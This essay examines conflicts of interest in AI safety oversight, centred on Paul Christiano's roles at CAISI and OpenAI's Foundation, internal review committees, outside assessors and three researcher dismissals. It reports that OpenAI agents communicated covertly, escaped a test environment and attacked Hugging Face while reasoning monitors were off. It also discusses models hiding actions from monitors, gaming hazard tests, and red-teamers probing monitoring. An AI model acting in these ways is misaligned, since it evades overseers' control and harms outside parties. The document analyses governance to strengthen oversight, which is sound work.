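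The Foundation also didn't say when the recusal began. Section 208's rule about job negotiations also applies to board seats. If Christiano and the Foundation negotiated over the seat during the summer, he should have stayed out of matters affecting the Foundation's finances from then on, and he may have done so. The law also covers ARC, because he runs it, but the Foundation's footnote concerns only OpenAI and model evaluations.

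CAISI is not in a good position to police any of this. One director lasted days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman became acting head while also running CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the office, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told AP that people at the office had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

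OGE's model screen depends on an attentive supervisor and gatekeepers, but an acting head running an entire agency may have little time to oversee Christiano or the gatekeepers. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss leaves more decisions to whoever knows the subject, and few people know AI testing as well as Christiano does. If CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders also can't check whether its methods changed after September.

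### Three requests from CAISI

Suppose Christiano is still an adviser, has no waiver, and gets three requests from CAISI. Section 208 applies to him because he sits on the board of the Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI.

CAISI might ask Christiano to evaluate a model made by one of OpenAI's rivals. Section 208 might allow this because, judging by OGE's library-contract example, any effect on OpenAI could count as indirect and speculative. The standard impartiality rule might not stop him either, since OpenAI would not be a party to the evaluation. But the Foundation promised that he would stay out of all model evaluations, which is probably stricter than what the law requires, so he would have to refuse.

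CAISI might also ask Christiano to comment on a draft standard for how many hours testers should spend trying to get around a model's safeguards. The standard names no company, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and a longer minimum could delay all their releases. Like the safety standards for trucks, this could be a particular matter under section 208. If the standard is binding, Christiano would probably have to recuse himself. If it is voluntary, a government lawyer might decide that its effect on OpenAI's finances is too uncertain to require recusal.

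The Foundation's promise is harder to apply to the draft standard. Someone could argue that a standard for every developer isn't "OpenAI-related" and that writing it isn't a model evaluation. If Christiano accepted both arguments and the standard was binding, he could help write it without breaking the promise and still break the law.

Finally, CAISI might ask him whom to hire to run its tests of cyberattack skills. Hiring a scientist normally has no direct and predictable effect on OpenAI's finances, and the promise doesn't cover it either, unless perhaps the candidate works for OpenAI. Yet the person he recommends could test OpenAI's models for years. He might name the best candidate, and an office losing staff needs good suggestions. But new employees may feel some loyalty to the person who recommended them, and may also share his views on which risks to test for.

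| CAISI's request | Section 208 | The Foundation's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a rival's model | May allow it | Must recuse |
| Comment on a testing standard for developers of the most capable models | Probably must recuse if the standard is binding | Unclear |
| Suggest whom to hire | Can normally take part | Not mentioned |

These requests are hypothetical. There is no public evidence that CAISI has made any of them since September, or that Christiano has used general guidance to help OpenAI.

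### What he could bring to OpenAI

The opposite concern is that Christiano could bring confidential government information to OpenAI. He designed and ran government tests of leading companies' models, according to Financial News. That means he has probably seen some confidential test results, though CAISI doesn't seem to have published a list of the tests he worked on.

Suppose CAISI found that people could get past an OpenAI rival's safeguard by splitting one dangerous request into ten harmless-looking ones, and OpenAI's safety committee is considering a similar safeguard. If Christiano tells the committee about the test, he reveals the rival's secret. If he asks whether anyone has tried splitting up a request, he reveals part of it. If he says nothing, the committee may approve a safeguard that he has good reason to think will fail.

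While Christiano remains a government employee, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for him to disclose companies' confidential business information without authorisation, and ethics rules bar him from improperly using nonpublic information to help himself or anyone else, including by giving advice. But as a director of the Foundation, he owes it his loyalty and best judgement. The two directors in *Weinberger* had similarly divided loyalties, but Christiano's position is harder in one respect, because sharing the information might make a product safer.

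Christiano could sit out the committee's discussion of the safeguard, or ask OpenAI to hire outside testers and let them choose their own methods. The Foundation promised neither. The only recusal its announcement describes is "as a Senior Technical Advisor", which limits his work for the government but not his work for OpenAI. The announcement includes no promise that he will step aside when the committee discusses how much access CAISI should get to a model, or how OpenAI should respond to CAISI's findings.

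Knowing the government's methods could also help OpenAI, even if it learned nothing about a rival. A developer that knew which dangerous requests were in an agency's hazard test could train its model to refuse only those. The model would score better but might be no safer. A rival's results may be out of date within months because new models arrive so quickly, but an agency may reuse a test for longer.

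Recusal can also keep CAISI from hearing about a danger that its own adviser knows about. Suppose Christiano learns at a board meeting that an OpenAI model has found a way to hide its actions from its monitors. CAISI would want to know, but he wouldn't be free to tell it, because he has promised to stay out of OpenAI-related matters there and the board will expect him to keep its discussions confidential. OpenAI could solve this by reporting the problem itself.

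### His reasons for joining

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk from AI if it "rises to the occasion". He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, and that the resulting progress could be too fast for people to keep control. He put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but called these numbers subjective and unstable. He did not think the AI industry as a whole, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

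If Christiano is right about the danger, he could do more good on OpenAI's board than by spending another year advising an office with a small budget and no permanent director. As a member of the safety committee, he can question the people who build the models before they release them. Few other candidates could offer his experience of developing training methods at OpenAI and then testing models for the government.

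CAISI has a similar reason to keep him. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to AP, and it would struggle to replace someone with his background. He can still do useful work there on safeguards that every developer could use. But whether OpenAI's board needs him is a separate question from whether he should hold both jobs. The case for both depends on how much useful government work he can still do after the recusal. If the recusal covers test design as well as testing, there may not be much.

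His aims also reduce the conflict somewhat. According to Fortune, OpenAI has formally promised to put safety decisions before financial ones, so as a director he doesn't have to choose profit over safety. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, his α may be high, because he and CAISI's staff want similar things. But he and the staff could still disagree about whether a particular OpenAI model is safe enough to release, and he would then have a duty to OpenAI that they don't have. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI would also lose value if a bad test result hurt sales.

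### Independence and candour

Some critics see the appointment as part of a wider effort by AI companies to influence regulation by hiring officials. Financial News gives other examples. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026, and Anthropic made Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, a director in February. Both had already left the White House. Christiano's case is more worrying because he seems to have kept his government job, but in the other cases nobody had to recuse. An official who hopes to work for a company in two years may treat it gently today, and a recusal that starts when he is offered the job would not prevent that.

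By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Christiano had not yet been appointed, so he can't have prompted the request as a director. A company trying to avoid government testing would be unlikely to ask for that, though a company might also prefer a tester it already knows and trusts.

Other critics worry that Christiano will no longer speak freely. One AI safety researcher with past ties to OpenAI resigned over the appointment from Constellation, a research community where Christiano's views are influential. The researcher argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity, and that by joining the board Christiano was in effect agreeing not to discuss AI companies honestly. Others replied that some thoughtful people should work inside powerful institutions, even if they can no longer speak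 freely in public, and some should stay independent.

Critics are right that Christiano signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, when he left in 2021. He acknowledged after his appointment that he had not discussed this publicly before. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was releasing most former employees from such clauses. Christiano disputes some of the critics' claims about what the agreement meant in practice. He also says he had no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST, so he had no shares to protect while he tested models for the government.

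Since joining the board, Christiano has spoken more candidly than his critics predicted. In his interview with Patel, speaking as a private citizen, he said that developers should pause some of their research until they can protect it from theft. In Toronto, he said that nobody has yet shown that current methods can control advanced AI, and he cited the attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, Antena 3 reported.

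But these were warnings about the whole industry, and the Hugging Face attack was already public. It would be harder for him to criticise a particular OpenAI release that his committee had allowed. He wrote in his statement that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge his recusal that way, because they can't see what he still works on at CAISI or who does the work he is recused from.

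## Internal safety review at AI developers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano joined, is an internal review board, meaning a body inside an organisation, or appointed by it, that reviews the organisation's own projects or releases. Members with a personal stake in one decision can recuse themselves from it. But some possible sources of bias come from OpenAI itself and affect every member. Universities and hospitals have faced a similar problem for decades, because they appoint the boards that decide whether their own researchers may experiment on people.

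### Research ethics boards

In the United States, an institutional review board reads the plan for a study before it starts and can demand changes or refuse permission. Federal regulations (45 CFR 46.107) bar members from reviewing any project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to provide information that the board requests. The exclusion is therefore partial. A surgeon on the board who wants to test a new hip joint can, if asked, tell the board how often the old one fails, but the other members judge the trial.

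Members have not always followed the rule. For *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (2006), Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 893 board members at 100 academic institutions. Of the roughly two-thirds who replied, 36% had some tie to industry in the previous year. Seventy-eight members said their board had reviewed a project sponsored by a company they had a tie to, or by one of its competitors. Of these 78, 23% never disclosed the tie and 19% always voted on such projects. Some may not have realised that a competitor's project counted as a conflict.

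The team repeated the survey in 2014 and published the results the following year. About a third of members still had industry ties, but those with a conflict disclosed it more often than before. Both surveys relied on members to report their own lapses, so they probably missed some.

### A conflict that every member shares

Suppose a hospital will earn $3 million by running a drug trial. Every member of its review board who is on the hospital's payroll has some interest in approving the trial, even those who have never dealt with the drug company. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members, only one of whom must come from outside the institution, and a majority must be present for most decisions. If the four employees on a five-member board all recused themselves, the outsider could not decide on the trial alone. The hospital must either accept the shared interest or send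 the study to a board elsewhere.

Hospitals can usually tolerate conflicts of interest on their review boards because one trial rarely affects a member's pay. At an AI developer, a single model may bring in much of the revenue, and many employees own shares. If a reviewer owns $2 million in shares and delaying a release would lower their value by 2%, the delay would cost her $40,000. Recusal works only if someone without the conflict can take over, and her replacement would probably own shares too.

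The federal rules also protect ethics boards by making their refusals binding. A hospital's managers may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has turned down. The board may still be too lenient towards its employer.

### OpenAI's two committees

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders first recommends what safeguards a new model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

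*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined an earlier version of the framework. Membership in the advisory group rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. The chief executive chose them after consulting the board, so an adviser who opposed a release was opposing the person who had appointed her.

The board's committee is more independent. Altman sat on it when the board created it in May 2024 but left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight body. The Decoder listed its members at that point as Kolter, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Together with the full board, they could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their safety concerns.

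Altman's departure from the committee resembles a permanent recusal. He gave up his seat and his vote, but the senior managers who brief the committee on each major release still work for him.

The committee gained stronger powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, in safety and security decisions. The Foundation's committee can require safety measures, including halting a release.

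Kolter testified during Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback, and that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions. OpenAI has not published which models were involved or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether it caught serious dangers or asked for routine paperwork.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, but until September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director by late October. Christiano, who is only an observer at the company, appears to meet that requirement. A director who sits on both boards may hear how much revenue a new model should bring in and then have to judge its safety without considering money. Such information seems hard to set aside, as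 it was for the judges who raised their awards after reading an inadmissible settlement demand.

The Foundation also owns a stake in OpenAI that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. If a long delay cut OpenAI's value by 2%, the Foundation would have about $4 billion less for its charitable work. Everyone on the committee, including Kolter and Christiano, shares that concern. It is a weaker influence than a personal shareholding would be, because none of them would receive the money personally, and a charity for the benefit of humanity has good reasons to avoid a disaster. But any member who stepped aside would leave the decision to colleagues with the same concern.

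A lawsuit has since given them another shared interest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 16 November, California sued over the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit also names the Foundation as a defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

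The committee is supposed to oversee OpenAI's investigation of the attack. A finding that poor oversight was to blame could help California win its case against the Foundation. The committee's members may be willing to reach that finding, but an investigator whom California wasn't suing would be easier to believe.

### Who writes the criteria

A committee that can halt a release still has to know when to do so. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, has three tiers for cyberattacks. One way for a model to reach the highest tier is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Suppose a model does this in four systems out of ten. Like the adviser in the hazard-test example, whoever decides what "many" means will largely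 decide the tier.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the security and compliance chiefs, the general counsel and other executives may propose changes to these criteria. The legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents any material change to the board's committee for oversight and publishes it, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The advisory group can propose a threshold and later advise on a model that comes close to it. Everyone on the list works for OpenAI, so the shared conflict affects the criteria as well as the decisions. The committee can object to a draft, but only after management has chosen which risks to measure and where to set the thresholds. OpenAI may ask outside experts to help assess risks and safeguards, but the framework doesn't require it to.

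Publishing safety frameworks lets outsiders check them. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's two frameworks and called the newer one a watered-down version of the older, the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers and applies to models it uses only internally, while the newer framework mostly covers models it has released. OpenAI says that it still uses both, and that the older one is for practices that go beyond what the law requires. But under California's AI safety law, OpenAI faces penalties for breaking the newer framework, so its weaker commitments are easier to enforce.

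OpenAI had also planned to add safeguards for the most dangerous category of model before it built one, but it had not done so by the time it classed its model Astra as having critical cyber abilities in the summer of 2026. In August, it announced that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. That was better than continuing under the old text, but the people drafting the new safeguards knew which model they would apply to.

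### Who supplies the evidence

The committee's members work part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. The restructuring agreements require the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. Staff on loan from the company to the committee would know more than newcomers but might expect to go back to their old managers.

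The events before the July attack show why staff matter. OpenAI's agents had been messaging one another on an improvised board since May, although they were supposed to be isolated. On 27 June, employees linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. The system that monitors a model's written reasoning had not been running on those tests.

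Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew any of this before the attack. If it didn't, its power to halt a release made no difference. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee would have had formal authority but little real authority.

Even fairly reliable people lose many warnings when they report through several layers. If a warning has to pass through three people or groups, and each passes it on with probability 0.8, it reaches the committee with probability 0.51. If the committee also employs someone to read the incident records, and she spots the problem half the time, the probability that the committee learns of it rises to 0.76. These figures are made up, and the gain would be smaller if the same mistake misled everyone.

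Each layer also has to decide whether a problem is serious. Caputo points out that if OpenAI's testing team saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. He suggests modeling the group on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The company's board would ratify appointments to the group, its members would be protected from removal, and its funding would not depend on the company's growth. He admits that such a group would slow the company down. Protection from removal can also keep an adviser who is wrong in place for longer.

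### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic tried to address the financial conflict at the top through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. Caputo notes that the trust's power is meant to grow over time. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trust chooses a growing share of directors, eventually a majority. It also wrote that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

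The trustees are therefore better placed than OpenAI's Foundation to ignore the share price, but they choose directors and don't test models. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, staff gathered the evidence about a model, and the chief executive and another senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether its safeguards were good enough. The same two people also proposed changes to the policy. The board approved these changes after consulting the trust, which gave disinterested people some say over the criteria.

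Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks its models pose and lets outsiders comment on the reports. The testing organisation METR published reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report, those on misaligned models and automated research. Such reviews don't bind the company, but they give the board and the trust a second opinion that management didn't write.

Google DeepMind relies more heavily on insiders. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it assigned the review of plans for dangerous models to internal councils. One of these, which covers the safety of artificial general intelligence, is led by Shane Legg, who is well qualified but co-founded the company whose models the council reviews. Google earns money from many other products, so a delay to one model should affect its employees' shares less than it would at OpenAI or Anthropic. Google employees'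 reputations and careers may still depend on that model.

### Auditors who report to the board

Large companies already employ internal auditors to check on their managers. These auditors examine whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what internal auditors could do at an AI developer.

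| Level of audit | What the auditor might check | How well the findings last | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether safety tests reveal what a model can really do | Badly, as models and methods of attack change | High |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work | Fairly well | Medium |
| Governance | Whether warnings reach the right people and who can override a decision | Best | Low |

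Developers have mostly paid for checks of the first kind. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the third. Yet auditors examining OpenAI's systems in spring 2026 might have discovered that its monitoring didn't cover every test, and auditors examining its governance might have asked who had to be told about suspicious agents. Neither audit would have required unusual expertise in AI, and the auditors could have found both gaps before any agent exploited them.

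Deciding when to audit is harder. Major models came out about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so three could appear between annual audits. They recommend auditing different things at different intervals. For instance, a developer could check its reporting lines once a year and its monitoring before each large training run.

They also compare staffing the audits with the company's own employees, who are less likely to leak its secrets, and with outsiders, who are more independent. They prefer a compromise in which an internal chief auditor brings in specialists and gives each only the access they need. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but it lets them choose who does the checking.

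An internal auditor has the same employer as everyone else, so reporting to the board is not enough to make her independent. If the chief executive can dismiss her or set her bonus, she has much the same reason to keep quiet as the employee who replaces him in a negotiation. The board's safety committee should hire and dismiss her, and she should own no shares. At OpenAI, she should report to the Foundation's committee rather than to the company's board, whose members must also consider sales.

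### Outside assessors with desks inside

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to the company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it.

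At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. The terms for METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the most complete that are public.

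| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share nearly everything | Staff on an approved list; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | An agreed set of questions; no access to internal Slack |
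| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These rules let readers learn that something is missing and how much it matters. But an assessor in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, needs the company's approval to publish anything.

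An unusual rule in OpenAI's terms bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This is Apollo's description, quoted in thezvi, a newsletter on AI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, and no document records it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could publish only that refusal, and readers might never learn what the claim was about.

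The approved list of people assessors can speak to creates a similar difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees help an assessor find blind spots. An employee with something awkward to report is unlikely to want OpenAI to know about the conversation beforehand. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

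That may be true, and the November agreements are only a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors will get source code, internal models and discussions with the engineers responsible. This is far more than outsiders usually see but less than Altman promised, and thezvi points out that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Gomez and colleagues found that kind of audit missing, so the assessors don't replace an internal auditor.

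METR's earlier work is the best evidence that invited outsiders can find problems. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research. METR reported new weaknesses at both companies. It also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and its report embarrassed OpenAI considerably.

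### Who chooses and pays the assessors

Both companies choose their own assessors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns about the same arrangement in proposed laws that would have private bodies certify AI developers. A certifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, whoever licenses it. The essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk, so it would have a strong reason to look carefully, but only at harms it might have to pay for.

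Anthropic says its evaluators should be independent, for instance by owning no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. OpenAI, by contrast, may pay its assessors in money or computing power but never makes payment depend on the result, according to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

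Paying an assessor the same amount for good and bad findings removes the crudest incentive to report good news, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to please the developer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their first six-week assessment with a longer one in 2027, with broader access. METR's second project at OpenAI still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. An assessor could be honest in everything it writes and still put off the most awkward question until the next assessment. METR can be less cautious than most about displeasing a developer, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

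Goodfire has a more direct conflict. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is evidence of independence, but OpenAI may try again. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing. That is a good use of its skills, as long as nobody counts it as an independent check.

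The assessors also have personal ties to people connected with OpenAI. METR began as a project of the centre that Christiano founded, and he now sits on the committee that might read its findings about OpenAI. His promise to recuse himself covers government work, not his work on this committee. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, was a founding member of Apollo. A tie to someone OpenAI dismissed could bias an assessor against the company as easily as for it. The field is so small that excluding everyone with a former colleague at OpenAI would leave few qualified assessors, but the assessors could publish their ties and choose people without such ties to write the conclusions.

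OpenAI is also trying to influence the emerging standards for outside evaluations with *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to design them. The company has run many such tests, so its advice may be good. But this general guidance comes from an organisation whose models the evaluators will judge, so other people should write the final standards.

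### Three dismissals

OpenAI's security staff asked to look at the phones of Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang before the company dismissed them. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some of their messages to him on the app Signal were set to disappear. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

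Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still working out during the investigation. Balesni was promoting an agreement among developers not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed OpenAI's secrets first.

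Wang had access to an executive's email for recruitment and says she had asked the company to remove that access. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and some of the messages no longer exist. Both accounts may be accurate if OpenAI had a rule against unapproved channels and its researchers reasonably believed that an unprecedented investigation required something more flexible. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and disappearing messages make it impossible to show later that nobody disclosed those designs.

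The dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI was right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or to raise concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably have fewer of them, and OpenAI's assessors depend on those conversations.

This problem is worse because the dispute was about model design. The researchers were worried that new designs might let models reason without writing down their steps, which would make them harder to monitor. But a model's design is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and even METR's generous terms at Anthropic exclude it. A rule meant to keep designs from competitors can therefore hide a safety problem from the people looking for it. Unlike a bank trader, who has no good reason to learn about a client's takeover, an assessor may have a very good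 reason to learn that a model's written reasoning no longer shows what it is doing.

A developer can protect its secrets and still let a warning reach people outside the company. It could tell an assessor how often its monitors miss misbehaviour without explaining the design that causes the misses. It could also clear one assessor to see the design and report only on the consequences. It could tell its own staff whom they may talk to outside the company, give them an approved way to do so, and keep a log. There would be less dispute now if such a log had recorded what Korbak and Balesni had permission to discuss.

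Employees also need a way to reach the committee without going through their managers. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member before his dismissal, so some researchers could evidently reach a director. The three sent their joint letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group only after they lost their jobs. A written right to contact the committee in confidence would help people who don't know a director, and would give the committee evidence not selected by management.

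The safeguards a reviewing body needs depend on where influence can enter, whether the conflicted adviser works for a government, a company or both.

| Where influence can enter | What recusal does | What an information screen does | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Nothing, if it covers only later cases | Nothing about criteria already in use | Authors without the conflict, and a fresh review of what the adviser wrote |
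| Choosing the agenda and staff | Little, unless it also covers general guidance | Stops the adviser from instructing a substitute about the case | Separate staff, whose pay and promotion the adviser doesn't control |
| Supplying the evidence | Little, if the adviser's subordinates still supply it | Stops the adviser from discussing it with them, but may also block warnings | Auditors who see the original records, and a protected route for staff to reach the deciders |
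| Briefing colleagues beforehand | Usually forbids it | Prevents it, if someone enforces the screen from the start | A log of contacts that begins when the conflict does |
| Discussing the case | Removes the adviser, except under partial exclusion | Keeps papers from the adviser and the adviser's views from the deciders | An independent expert to fill the gap |
| Answering questions | Varies, since some rules allow it | Blocks answers unless the rules make an exception | Written questions and answers, and a second opinion |
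| Voting | Removes the adviser's vote | Adds nothing | A replacement, where an empty seat would count as a no |
| Reviewing the result | Covers an appeal, but often not the next revision of the criteria | Keeps the case file from the adviser | Published reasons, and a reviewer who took no part |
| An interest that every member shares | Leaves nobody to decide | Leaves the interest in place | Deciders from outside the organisation, whom it can't dismiss |
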